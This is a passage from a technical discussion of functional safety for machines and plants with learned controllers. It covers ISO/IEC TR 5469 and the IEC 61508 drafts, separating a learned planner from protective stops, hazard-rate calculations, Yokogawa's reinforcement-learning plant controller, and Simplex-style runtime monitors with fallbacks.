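None of these classifications is binding. TR 5469 is a technical report, which ISO and IEC publish for information, and it presents both the scheme and the table as examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition, states its purpose as helping developers use AI appropriately by "fostering awareness" of risk factors, methods and constraints. A manufacturer cannot be certified as conforming to the table, and an assessor cannot reject a planner just because it falls in the class III column.

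IEC has included the technology classes, as "software technology classes", in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1, a standard that does impose requirements. The draft's scope clause applies the standard directly to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in the note about hardware, so the clause gives a manufacturer no way to qualify a class III network, even on a computer suitable for SIL 2.

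The clause does not use the usage levels and hardly needs them, because IEC 61508-3 already applies only to software that is part of a safety-related system or helps to develop one, which roughly corresponds to levels A and B. The planner falls into neither category, so the draft does not restrict its class, as long as the planner stays outside the safety function and the hazard analysis accounts for what it can do. This avoids the problem at level C and seems more sensible than the result in TR 5469.

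The draft of part 3 is inconsistent with part 1. Its scope clause lists classes I, II and III together as software to which the standard applies and sets no condition on classes II and III, although its notes refer to TR 5469 and TS 22440 (IEC, 2025). The two parts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, and one of the numbers in part 1 leads to the definition of direct verification instead. These are probably editing mistakes, since it would make little sense to leave class III out of the general requirements and then admit it in the software part.

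Neither draft contains techniques for assuring a neural network. In part 3, IEC covers AI only by referring to external guidance. The headings of a new annex called "Data Driven Systems" concern systems with a few or many configurable parameters, such as the length of a protective field, rather than neural networks.

IEC registered the final draft of part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November. IEC's entry for part 1 records the close of voting but no result, and still lists the new edition as in development. If the national committees have approved the draft, only editorial corrections should remain before publication in early 2027.

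IEC's summary of the final draft does not reproduce the scope clause, so it does not show whether the wording on class III has changed. There is some evidence that the approach has not changed. The summary describes the treatment of AI in part 1 in almost the same words as the 2025 draft, as a clarification of the scope with references to external guidance. The summary of part 3, however, no longer lists AI among the changes. The committee may have removed the conflicting item, or it may not have considered a reference to other documents worth listing.

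### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The class II route depends on TS 22440, which is not yet finished. It will be a technical specification, a type of document that can contain requirements but that ISO and IEC use for subjects not ready for a full standard. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, argues that industries struggle to adopt AI because the general functional safety standards do not cover it comprehensively. It names autonomous mobile robots among the first safety-critical uses and notes that the road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800 has already drawn on TR 5469.

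The specification has three parts, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples of application in part 3. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for part 1, it covers three situations:

- AI inside a safety function, such as the person detector.
- A conventional safety function that makes a system with AI safe, such as the protective stop on a robot with a learned planner.
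- AI that helps to design, develop or verify a safety function, such as the network that writes code for the safety controller.

These correspond closely to the usage levels, with A in the first situation, C and D in the second, and B in the third. The second situation is particularly useful for machine builders because it treats a conventional stop around a learned planner as something that needs its own requirements. The specification applies to all types of AI but has specific details on machine learning. Developers have to use it with the relevant functional safety standard, so it will not replace IEC 61508 for the person detector.

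A joint group is writing it, with members from the ISO/IEC committee for AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, as BSI explains. It began as a single document, but that project ended on 6 May 2024, when ISO/IEC registered parts 1 and 2 as separate projects. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, closed on 10 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version, and the experts normally have to answer the comments and hold another vote before publication.

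TS 22440 could therefore appear after the new edition of IEC 61508. If the 2025 wording survives, the new edition would then cover the software of a class II person detector only in combination with requirements that nobody has published yet. Part 1 of the draft does not list TS 22440 among its normative references, the documents needed to apply the standard. Until TS 22440 is published, a manufacturer would have to agree on the additional requirements with an assessor case by case, probably using TR 5469 as a starting point.

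## Separating the learned controller from the safety function

A manufacturer who cannot qualify a learned controller can still use it by keeping it outside the safety function. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion article in EHS Today, treats this as a rule without exceptions for warehouses. Running the controller on its own computer helps, but the controller can still affect the protective stop through shared parts, settings it can change, and the way it drives.

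### What "outside" requires

The planner is outside the protective stop if the stop would still be good enough with a much worse planner. The designer therefore claims no risk reduction from the planner and specifies the stop as if the planner avoided nobody. A manufacturer can't put a controller outside the safety function just by calling it ordinary control. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Functional Safety* that a control function falls within functional safety if safety depends on it working continuously in normal operation, as in many machines and in railway signalling.

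The planner must also be unable to block the stop or change its settings, whether through a fault, a bad output or an ordinary command.

The hardest condition to meet is that no single cause may both disable the stop and make the planner dangerous. Lundteigen explains that risk reduction relies on the safety measures being independent, so that a fault in one does not affect the others. A figure in part 5 of IEC 61508 covers causes that the ordinary control system and the safety system share.

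Lundteigen's example of a hazard study shows how a control system can cause the hazard it is listed as a barrier against. The pressure in a vessel that separates gas from liquid rises because the control valve at the outlet closes when it should not. The study lists three existing barriers: the control system, which regulates the pressure with an outlet valve; a safety function that closes the inlet valve; and a mechanical relief valve. If the valve that closed is the one the control system uses, the control system caused the pressure rise and cannot count as protection against it. The other two barriers still work because they use different valves.

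### Means of separation

The most straightforward way to separate the planner from the safety function is to run them on separate hardware. The planner runs on a computer with a graphics chip, and the safety controller is a small device with its own processor, memory and program. If the planner's computer crashes, the safety controller keeps working. An assessor can check most of this from the wiring diagram without knowing anything about neural networks.

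Both computers still act on the same wheels, so the stop needs priority at the actuator. The contactors sit between the battery and the motor electronics, and the brakes close when they lose power. The planner can keep commanding 1.5 m/s, but the motors cannot respond without power. If only the motor electronics' software enforced the priority, that software would belong to the safety path and would have to meet the same requirements.

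Chemical plants often give a safety function priority over the controller with a solenoid valve, which releases the air pressure that holds a control valve open. A spring then closes the control valve, regardless of the controller's output. This saves the cost of a second large valve, but if the control valve sticks open, neither the controller nor the safety function can close it. A separate shut-off valve in the same pipe avoids this problem.

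Communication should run only from the safety controller to the planner. The planner needs a signal when a stop has occurred so that it can choose another route. An electrical contact is enough to carry this signal, and the planner's computer cannot send anything back through it. A network cable carries data in both directions, so the designer would have to add a device that physically blocks the return path, or restrict what the safety controller accepts.

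Even a one-way signal can change how a learned planner behaves. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries out actions and training favours those that earn a high score. If the score counts deliveries per hour and subtracts nothing for protective stops, training may well produce a planner that drives up to people at full speed and brakes only when the scanner triggers a stop. The stop works as before, but it has to act far more often.

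Technicians should be able to change the length of the protective field only with a password and a direct connection, and the safety controller should not start if the stored settings do not match their checksum. The planner's parameters also need to be locked, because TR 5469 excludes learning in service at usage level C. If the planner changed every night, any estimate of how often the stop has to act would also be out of date within a day.

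### Sharing one computer

A second computer adds expense, takes up space and uses battery power, so a manufacturer may want to run the planner and the safety program on one chip. IEC 61508-3 then treats all the software on that chip as safety-related unless the developers show that failures of the non-safety software cannot affect the safety functions. Without such evidence, the planner, with its millions of parameters, would need the same systematic capability as the few lines of code that open the contactors.

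The 2010 edition has an informative annex, Annex F, on how to achieve this non-interference. It distinguishes between independence in space, where one program cannot change the data another uses, and independence in time, where one program cannot make another fail by taking too much processor time or locking a resource both need.

To separate programs in space, the annex suggests hardware memory protection, or an operating system that gives each program its own memory area and uses such hardware to enforce it. To separate them in time, it suggests measures such as fixed time slots, strict priorities, and "time fences" that end a program when it overruns its allotted time. A hypervisor can provide several of these measures.

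Suppose the safety program has to run every 10 milliseconds and takes 2 milliseconds, while the planner's network needs 60 milliseconds for each set of images. The hypervisor interrupts the network every 10 milliseconds and gives the safety program a fixed slot. But the two programs may share the connection to the memory, and the safety program might take 5 milliseconds while the network is loading its parameters. A 3-millisecond slot would then pass every test with the planner idle but be too short during that loading. Graphics chips can also often write to main memory without going through the processor, which bypasses the processor's memory protection, so the developers need separate hardware to check those writes.

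The hypervisor becomes part of the safety argument and needs the systematic capability that the safety function requires. It separates only software, so a hardware fault such as an overheating chip or a clock running at the wrong speed affects both programs. A watchdog, a separate timer that cuts the drive power when the safety program stops reporting on time, catches many of these failures but misses some, such as a wrong calculation that finishes on time.

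### Where separation leaks

Sharing a sensor between the planner and the safety function is an easy mistake to make because it saves money. If the planner navigates with the robot's safety laser scanner, a single undetected fault can both create the danger and remove the protection. For example, the scanner might report four metres for a person who is one metre away. The planner would then speed up as if the aisle were clear, and the protective stop would not act. A planner with its own cameras might still steer around the person. Safety scanners detect many of their own faults, so this failure is unlikely.

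A shared power supply does less harm when the safe state needs no power. If the battery dies, the planner stops and the brakes close. An abnormal voltage that damages both computers is more dangerous, because the safety controller might fail with its outputs switched on. Sharing a supply is even worse if the safety function needs power to act. For example, a reactor might need a pump to inject coolant in an emergency. If the normal cooling pump runs on the same supply, a power cut can cause the emergency and also stop the emergency pump.

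Muting temporarily suspends a protective device so that normal work can continue. The robot has to drive under a rack to lift it, and the rack's legs would trigger the scanner. The planner therefore sends the safety controller a request to mute the scanner or switch to a shorter protective field. If the safety controller grants every request, the planner can disable the stop with an ordinary message, and the separate hardware provides very little protection.

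The designer can solve this by making the request necessary but not sufficient. The safety controller should switch to the shorter field only if its own sensors confirm that the robot is at a rack and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s, and it should switch back after a few seconds. At that speed, the robot stops within

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.09 m,

so a field of 0.2 m is long enough. The speed has to come from a sensor in the safety path. If the safety controller relied on the planner's figure and the robot was really driving at 1.5 m/s, it would travel 0.3 m before the brakes took hold, and would hit a person at the edge of the field at full speed.

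Writable limits are a less obvious problem because nobody has to switch anything off. A controller on the plant network may store the temperature at which a reactor shuts down. An optimisation program that can write to the network might raise that limit from 180 °C to 195 °C, perhaps because somebody gave it access to all the controller's settings instead of only the ones it needed. The safety function would then pass every test of its sensor, logic and valve, but act too late. The safety controller itself has to block such changes, because a rule in the learned controller's software against writing to certain addresses is only as reliable as that software.

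### Two limits on what an ordinary controller may claim

A designer has to assume some failure rate for the ordinary control system, since its failures are one reason the safety function has to act. If the manufacturer does not designate the control system as safety-related, IEC 61508-1 does not allow a claimed dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is one dangerous failure in about 11 years. The claim also needs support, such as operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or data on similar equipment, and the control system has to be independent of the safety-related systems.

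IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets a second limit. An ordinary control system can prevent accidents as well as cause them. If the cooling water fails, for example, a controller may reduce the feed before the reactor gets too hot. Under IEC 61511-1, a control system that does not meet the standard's requirements for safety systems can receive credit for reducing the risk by no more than a factor of 10. The designer may therefore assume that the controller handles nine cooling failures out of ten, but not 99 out of 100. The credit does not apply if the controller itself caused the upset.

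Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 begins at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or a risk reduction of 10. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate or a greater risk reduction has to develop the system to the corresponding SIL.

Taking no credit for a learned controller is simpler than claiming the factor of 10, and usually costs less than defending the claim. Once the risk calculation depends on the controller, the controller is critical to safety, like the learned brake check, and is hard to defend as level C. The statistical evidence would be easier to get, because 30 representative upsets without a failure would support a failure probability below one in ten at 95% confidence, and a team could run those in a simulator in an afternoon.

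### How a learned controller can increase the risk without touching the trip

The hardest connection to remove between a learned controller and a safety function is the equipment they both act on. For example, a reactor might have a trip, a safety function that shuts off the feed when the temperature reaches 180 °C. The trip has its own sensor, logic and valve. The old controller kept the reactor at 165 °C. The new one has learned that hotter runs produce more, so it keeps the reactor at 175 °C. Disturbances that used to be harmless now raise the temperature to 180 °C, even if no wires connect the controller to the trip.

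The effect on the risk is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose the trip develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate of *L* = 0.01 per year, and technicians test it and repair any failure every *T* = 1 year. Demands arrive at random, *d* times a year on average. If the trip fails at time *s* after a test, an accident follows if at least one demand arrives in the remaining time *T* − *s*. The probability of that is 1 − e^(−*d*(*T* − *s*)). Averaging over all possible failure times gives the hazard rate, the expected number of accidents per year:

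*H* = (*L*/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−*d*(*T* − *s*))) d*s* = *L*[1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*))/(*dT*)]

The formula assumes that *LT* is small and that people repair the trip after an accident.

| Demands per year | Hazard rate per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,070 years |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 270 years |
| 5 | 0.0080 | 125 years |
| 50 | 0.0098 | 102 years |

If the new controller raises demands from one in ten years to five a year, accidents become about 17 times as likely, even though the trip is unchanged. One demand in ten years is also close to the best case a designer can assume, because the limit in IEC 61508-1 already implies 0.088 demands a year from controller failures alone.

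The trip's SIL changes too. With the old controller's 0.1 demands a year, the trip is in low demand mode, and its PFDavg of *LT*/2 = 0.005 is in the SIL 2 range. With the new controller's five demands a year, it is in high demand mode, where the SIL range depends only on the failure rate. That rate is 0.01 per year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. A certificate that was correct with the old controller would therefore be misleading with the new one.

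When demands are rare, *H* is roughly *d* × *LT*/2, the number of demands a year multiplied by PFDavg. Designers often use this shortcut, but at five demands a year it gives 0.025 accidents a year, which is higher than the trip's failure rate. The true accident rate levels off as demands increase because each failure can cause only one accident before somebody repairs the trip.

The plant could test the trip more often. *H* depends on *d* and *T* only through their product, so 50 times as many demands require tests 50 times as often, or about once a week. Engineers could also make the trip more reliable. *H* can never exceed *L*, so a trip with *L* = 0.0005 per year would keep the hazard rate at its old level however the controller behaved. That rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. However, very frequent demands could wear out the valve and raise *L* again. The cheapest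 solution is probably to keep the learned controller further from the trip temperature, although that gives up part of the benefit that justified buying it.

Engineers can at least notice the problem early, because each trip leaves a record. If the demand rate were still 0.1 per year, the probability of two trips within the first year would be only about 0.5%. A learned controller can also lower the hazard rate. If operators used to cause five trips a year and the controller causes one, the rate falls from 0.0080 to 0.0037.

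The reactor's controller has the same problem under TR 5469 as the warehouse planner. Because it changes the demand rate, it sits at level C even if the plant has blocked every other way it could affect the trip, and a class III model at that level falls outside what TR 5469 can support. Yet according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the scope clause includes "non-AI safety related functions to ensure safety for an AI controlled equipment", which describes the reactor and its trip. An engineer who builds the reactor with a class III controller therefore has to base the safety argument on the trip's performance under the worst demand rate, not on the classification table.

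### Yokogawa's learned controller in a chemical plant

One learned controller has been running part of a chemical plant for more than four years. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested it in 2022 on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. This one purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Before the test, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The magazine produced the article with Yokogawa's support, and most of the published evidence comes from the companies involved.

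The controller uses an algorithm called FKDPP, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred. For the next six months it only made recommendations, which operators checked and entered by hand. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it then set the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators would have made over 3,000 rounds of adjustments in that time. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over, and all of the product met its specification.

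The test continued after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller worked despite seasonal temperature differences of about 40 °C and that the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant. It used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. This figure does not cover the steam consumption of the whole plant.

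The plant kept its existing safety interlocks, which block or stop an operation unless certain conditions hold. The companies also limited the controller's outputs with fixed rules, planned how to respond if it malfunctioned, and let operators switch it off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the model "was never the only safety barrier". That is a weaker condition than not counting the model as a safety barrier at all, since it could still have been one of several.

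The published description also doesn't fully establish how independent the interlocks are. Yokogawa connected the learned controller to CENTUM VP, the plant's ordinary control system, which contains various interlocks and works alongside emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. An emergency shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves could meet all the conditions for separation, but an interlock inside CENTUM VP shares at least part of that system with the controller it is supposed to protect against. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara researcher who worked on the algorithm, praised the project for integrating production and safety in one system. Plant operators may well find that convenient, but a functional safety assessor would want to know exactly what the two share.

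The operating record is impressive for a learned controller but short by the standards of functional safety. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in the 840 hours, they support a claim no lower than about 3.6 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour at 95% confidence, or 31 a year. Four years without a dangerous failure would support about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly nine times the lowest rate that IEC 61508-1 allows for an ordinary control system. A count of how often the interlocks and the emergency shutdown had to act before and after the change would be more useful. The published results cover only steam, quality and the operators' workload, so nobody outside the companies can calculate whether the demand rate rose or fell. It may have fallen, given how steady the column seems to have been.

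The controller is probably at level C, but it need not be class III. It sets two valves from plant measurements without having to recognise anything in camera images, and Yokogawa lists explainable operation among the controller's features. An assessor might accept additional methods for it that would not be enough for the warehouse planner.

Yokogawa has since moved to larger processes. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15% in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity use. The company introduced the controllers in three phases and again connected them to CENTUM VP to use the plant's existing safety functions.

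Yokogawa made learned control a standard feature of its CENTUM control system in release R7.02, on sale since 19 November 2026 (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). The learned control block runs in the same field controller as the ordinary control loops, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news item. This would not affect a separate emergency shutdown system. But if a plant relies for safety on interlocks in that field controller, its engineers would have to show that the learned block cannot overwrite the interlocks' data or delay them.

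## Monitoring the learned controller and switching to a fallback

Clause 10.2.2 of TR 5469 describes one way to build conventional protection around a learned controller. The learned controller runs the machine while a monitor checks for signs of danger. When the monitor finds one, it switches to a fallback, which can be a conventional controller or a power cut. The warehouse robot's protective stop is the simplest version, with the scanner and safety controller as the monitor and the brakes as the fallback.

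Morikawa and Matsubara explain that, under the functional safety standards, the learned component no longer counts as safety-related if the monitor is sufficiently independent of it, but the monitor then needs the integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. That requirement now applies to equipment that people can specify and check.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of monitoring a controller and switching to a fallback is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex so that factories could upgrade control software without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers had found a way to improve the product, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt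 to change the control program had halted the process. With Simplex, engineers could run a new controller alongside a trusted one and switch to the trusted one if anything went wrong.

Sha and his colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. They invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran and add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

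The best-known account is Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes its architecture as one that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why it works. Engineers often cannot tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but they may be able to tell whether the machine would still be stable after carrying it out. The system therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the others, even though they may not be correct.

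This avoids much of the problem of the planner's missing specification, because nobody has to decide whether the robot should pass a standing worker at 40 cm or 60 cm, as long as the brakes can still prevent a collision.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

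According to Sha, three properties need to be verified: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults that the designers have assumed. None of these depends on how good the complex controller is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the complex controller. For example, the fallback for a robot that delivers pallets can be brakes that stop it.

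### When the switch has to happen

A fallback can keep the machine safe only if it takes over early enough. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines a recoverable region of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. No state in the region may be dangerous, and the fallback must keep any machine that starts in the region inside it.

The monitor cannot wait until the machine reaches the edge of this region, because sensing, computing and switching all take time. Call the total delay δ, the machine's present state *x* and the recoverable region *R*. Let Reach(*x*, δ) be all the states that the machine could get into during the delay, whatever the learned controller commands. The learned controller may stay in charge only as long as

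Reach(*x*, δ) ⊆ *R*,

which means that every one of those states is still recoverable. A monitor that sees each command before the motors do can check that command alone, which leaves the learned controller more freedom.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the check. Engineers can shrink the region by the largest change possible in one time step, simulate the proposed command one step ahead, or compute the full set of reachable states. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies the third method to vehicles with learned controllers. The system switches to a safety controller if the positions the vehicle could reach within a short time overlap with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach.

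For the warehouse robot, a pocket calculator is enough. The robot's stopping distance of 1.05 m fits inside the 1.2 m protective field, which is enough for somebody who is standing still. But stopping also takes 1.2 seconds, 0.2 for the reaction and 1.0 for the braking. A person who walks towards the robot at a brisk 1.6 m/s covers another 1.92 m in those 1.2 seconds, so the stop must begin when the two are

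1.05 m + 1.92 m = 2.97 m

apart, plus allowances for measurement error. If it began at 1.2 m, the robot would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when they met.

This sum does not include the learned planner. Engineers can measure the robot's top speed, reaction time and braking, and they can choose a walking speed that few people exceed. They could replace the planner with a different one without changing the result, provided that conventional equipment enforces the top speed. But each extra tenth of a second before the brakes take hold adds 0.31 m to the result, because the robot and the person are approaching each other at 3.1 m/s.

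A slower robot needs less room, only 1.04 m at 0.5 m/s, so a designer might let the safety controller adjust the field to the robot's current speed. The calculation must then allow for the planner speeding up during the reaction time, or safety will depend on the planner not doing so. At a steady 1.0 m/s, the stop must begin at 1.92 m. But if the planner accelerates at 1.5 m/s² until the brakes take hold, the robot reaches 1.3 m/s and the distance grows to 2.50 m.

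The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. In the original Simplex, the fallback kept control until somebody re-enabled the complex controller by hand. Phan and colleagues return control automatically, but only once the machine is well inside the recoverable region. Their simulated rover switches to its fallback if the next command would leave too little room to brake. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, that means less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. The learned controller takes over again only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. If both switches used the same threshold, control could pass back and forth several times a second.

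### What the monitor should check

A monitor can check the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the machine's behavior. A manufacturer can claim much more safety for some of these options than for others.

| What the monitor checks | Example on the robot | Main weakness | Suitable for an integrity claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Does the image resemble the training images? | Misses errors on familiar images | Hardly |
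| Internal activations | How confident is the network? | Networks can be confident and wrong | Hardly |
| Outputs | Is the command plausible? | An ordinary command can be dangerous | Only together with the machine's state |
| Machine state | How far away is the nearest object, and how fast is the robot moving? | Depends on suitable sensors and a correct model of the machine | Yes |

Input monitors are usually out-of-distribution detectors, which estimate whether an input differs from the training data. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs are as complex as images. An article in the online magazine of Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for cognitive systems, describes a framework that uses an out-of-distribution detector. When it detects unfamiliar circumstances, it triggers intervention by an outside supervisor,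 which can be a rule-based controller, a safe stop or a person.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful because a network is more likely to fail on them, but it does not measure danger. A new poster on the warehouse wall may set off the detector without endangering anybody, and the detector may give no warning when the planner fails to detect a worker in an ordinary image.

False alarms are also a problem. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar images and checks ten a second, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. To keep to one false alarm per eight-hour shift, it could wrongly flag at most one image in 288,000. Requiring several flagged images in a row would help less than it seems to, because consecutive images are so similar.

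A monitor can use internal signals, such as the strength of a network's activations, as a measure of confidence, but TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The monitor would then detect nothing unusual, even though the answer was wrong.

An output monitor can compare the planner's command with fixed limits or with a simpler planner's command. This catches absurd commands, such as a sharp turn at full speed. But a command to drive straight ahead at 1.5 m/s, which is sensible in an empty aisle, is dangerous when somebody is standing 80 cm away, so the monitor also needs data on where people are.

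That leaves the machine's state as the best basis for an integrity claim. Distance and speed have true values that a tester can check, and manufacturers sell sensors for both with a known integrity level. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) made the same choice for a small rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The rover's learned controller could use a camera, but its monitor relied only on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They point out that certified lidars exist and that processing lidar data does not necessarily require a learned component.

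A state monitor can respond only to what its sensors detect, so one that relies on a scanner near the floor will miss a pipe at chest height. The other kinds of monitor can reduce how often the state monitor has to act. For example, an out-of-distribution detector could slow the robot down in an unfamiliar part of the warehouse, as long as the risk calculation does not count the detector as a risk reduction measure.

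### Experiments with learned controllers

In simulation, Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to drive their rover past 12 obstacles to a target and ran it 10,000 times from random starting points. The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of these runs. While the fallback was driving, the system retrained the network on the situations that had caused trouble. In tests from 1,000 starting points before and after the retraining, the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

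The warehouse planner must not learn in service, but its manufacturer could record the difficult situations, retrain the planner elsewhere and test it before releasing an update.

A monitor can spoil a network's training. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable command with one from the fallback, so the training never included the consequences of those commands. On their own, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such commands during training proposed none.

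Real machines are harder to predict than simulated ones. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system to keep a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s within 1 m of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the current command would take the robot. If a conventional path-following controller might not be able to recover from there, the monitor switched to that controller.

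In an idealised simulation, predicting a single step of 0.05 seconds was enough. Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The same rule failed badly on the real robot.

| Prediction | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

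The switching rule was the same in both cases, but its model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot needed a prediction fifteen times as long as the ideal one. Engineers can easily make the same mistake with a stopping distance if they take the braking figures from a data sheet and never test the brakes on a dusty floor.

Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot along a real urban route three times. The monitor, now predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, stepped in about once per run for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. This is encouraging, but three runs are very few. In the earlier tests with the 0.75-second prediction, the fallback took control 70 times without a violation. Even if those cases were representative, they would only show that the fallback fails less than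 about 4% of the time. A safety claim would have to rest mainly on how the monitor and the fallback were designed and checked.

Nesti and colleagues ran their learned controllers and monitors on one chip, separated by a hypervisor. In the rover test, the learned controller steered through a corridor while the monitor checked the lidar distances. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, and an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the learned controller could drive again. The monitor ran on a stripped-down Linux with general-purpose robot software. These are adequate for demonstrating the principle, but both would be very difficult to qualify for a real safety function.

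### The Fraunhofer architecture for Hitachi

From August 2024 to March 2025, Fraunhofer IKS used the TR 5469 pattern directly to develop a safety architecture for Hitachi, a Japanese company that wants to use learned controllers in manufacturing robots. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), the test case was a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered the shared workspace in various ways. The arm's planner had learned its movements by reinforcement learning.

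The researchers began with a general list of AI risks and identified those that mattered for this arm. For each one, they chose a countermeasure that works while the robot is running. Fraunhofer IKS groups these measures into self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking. Together they surround the planner with an "AI Safety Envelope" meant to turn an unreliable function into a reliable subsystem.

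The team tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios, recording how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed its task. Every measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone, so no single measure was enough to make every scenario safe. In their paper, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues conclude that their method produces measures that effectively safeguard the learned planner.

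The envelope reduced productivity because it sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, the English account of the project, describes this loss as acceptable.

The project is good evidence that engineers can choose monitors systematically rather than ad hoc, but weaker evidence for an integrity level. The simulated people moved only in the ways the researchers had programmed, and a higher rate of safe runs does not yet establish a bound on dangerous failures per hour. For a real arm, the manufacturer would still need to identify which parts of the envelope the safety claim depends on and develop those parts to the required level.

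### Monitors that are themselves learned

A monitor that carries the safety claim largely moves the problem if it too contains a neural network. TR 5469 permits learned monitors but expects developers to justify how independent the monitor is from the controller. Independence alone is not enough, because a network that watches for people and triggers the stop lacks a specification and needs millions of hours of testing, as the person detector does.

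The monitor can sometimes be conventional even if both controllers are learned. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally propose unsafe commands. The safety argument then depends on the checks and the aircraft model they use. According to Jäger and colleagues, such systems fall back on a stored safe plan if the check takes too long, but they risk missing their deadlines on small computers.

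*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional monitor that can use some information from a learned component. The monitor finds obstacles with lidar and geometry, without any learning, and brakes if the learned driving system has missed one. In simulation, the learned system alone hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, and adding the monitor prevented every collision.

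However, the monitor had no data on lane positions. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished all ten runs safely with the learned system alone, but only one with the monitor added, because the monitor kept stopping it. When the monitor used lane positions from the learned system, the car finished seven.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe when only the obstacle detector fails, provided the learned information does not come from the detector or from anything the detector depends on. If lane detection fails as well, the monitor may ignore an obstacle directly ahead.

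The effect can be large. Suppose both detectors have failed, and the wrong lanes cause a crash with 10% probability and the missed obstacle, independently, with 90%. Without a monitor, the probability of a crash is 91%. With a monitor that ignores lane data, it is 10%. If the monitor uses the lane data and the error causes it to fail half the time, it is about 50%.

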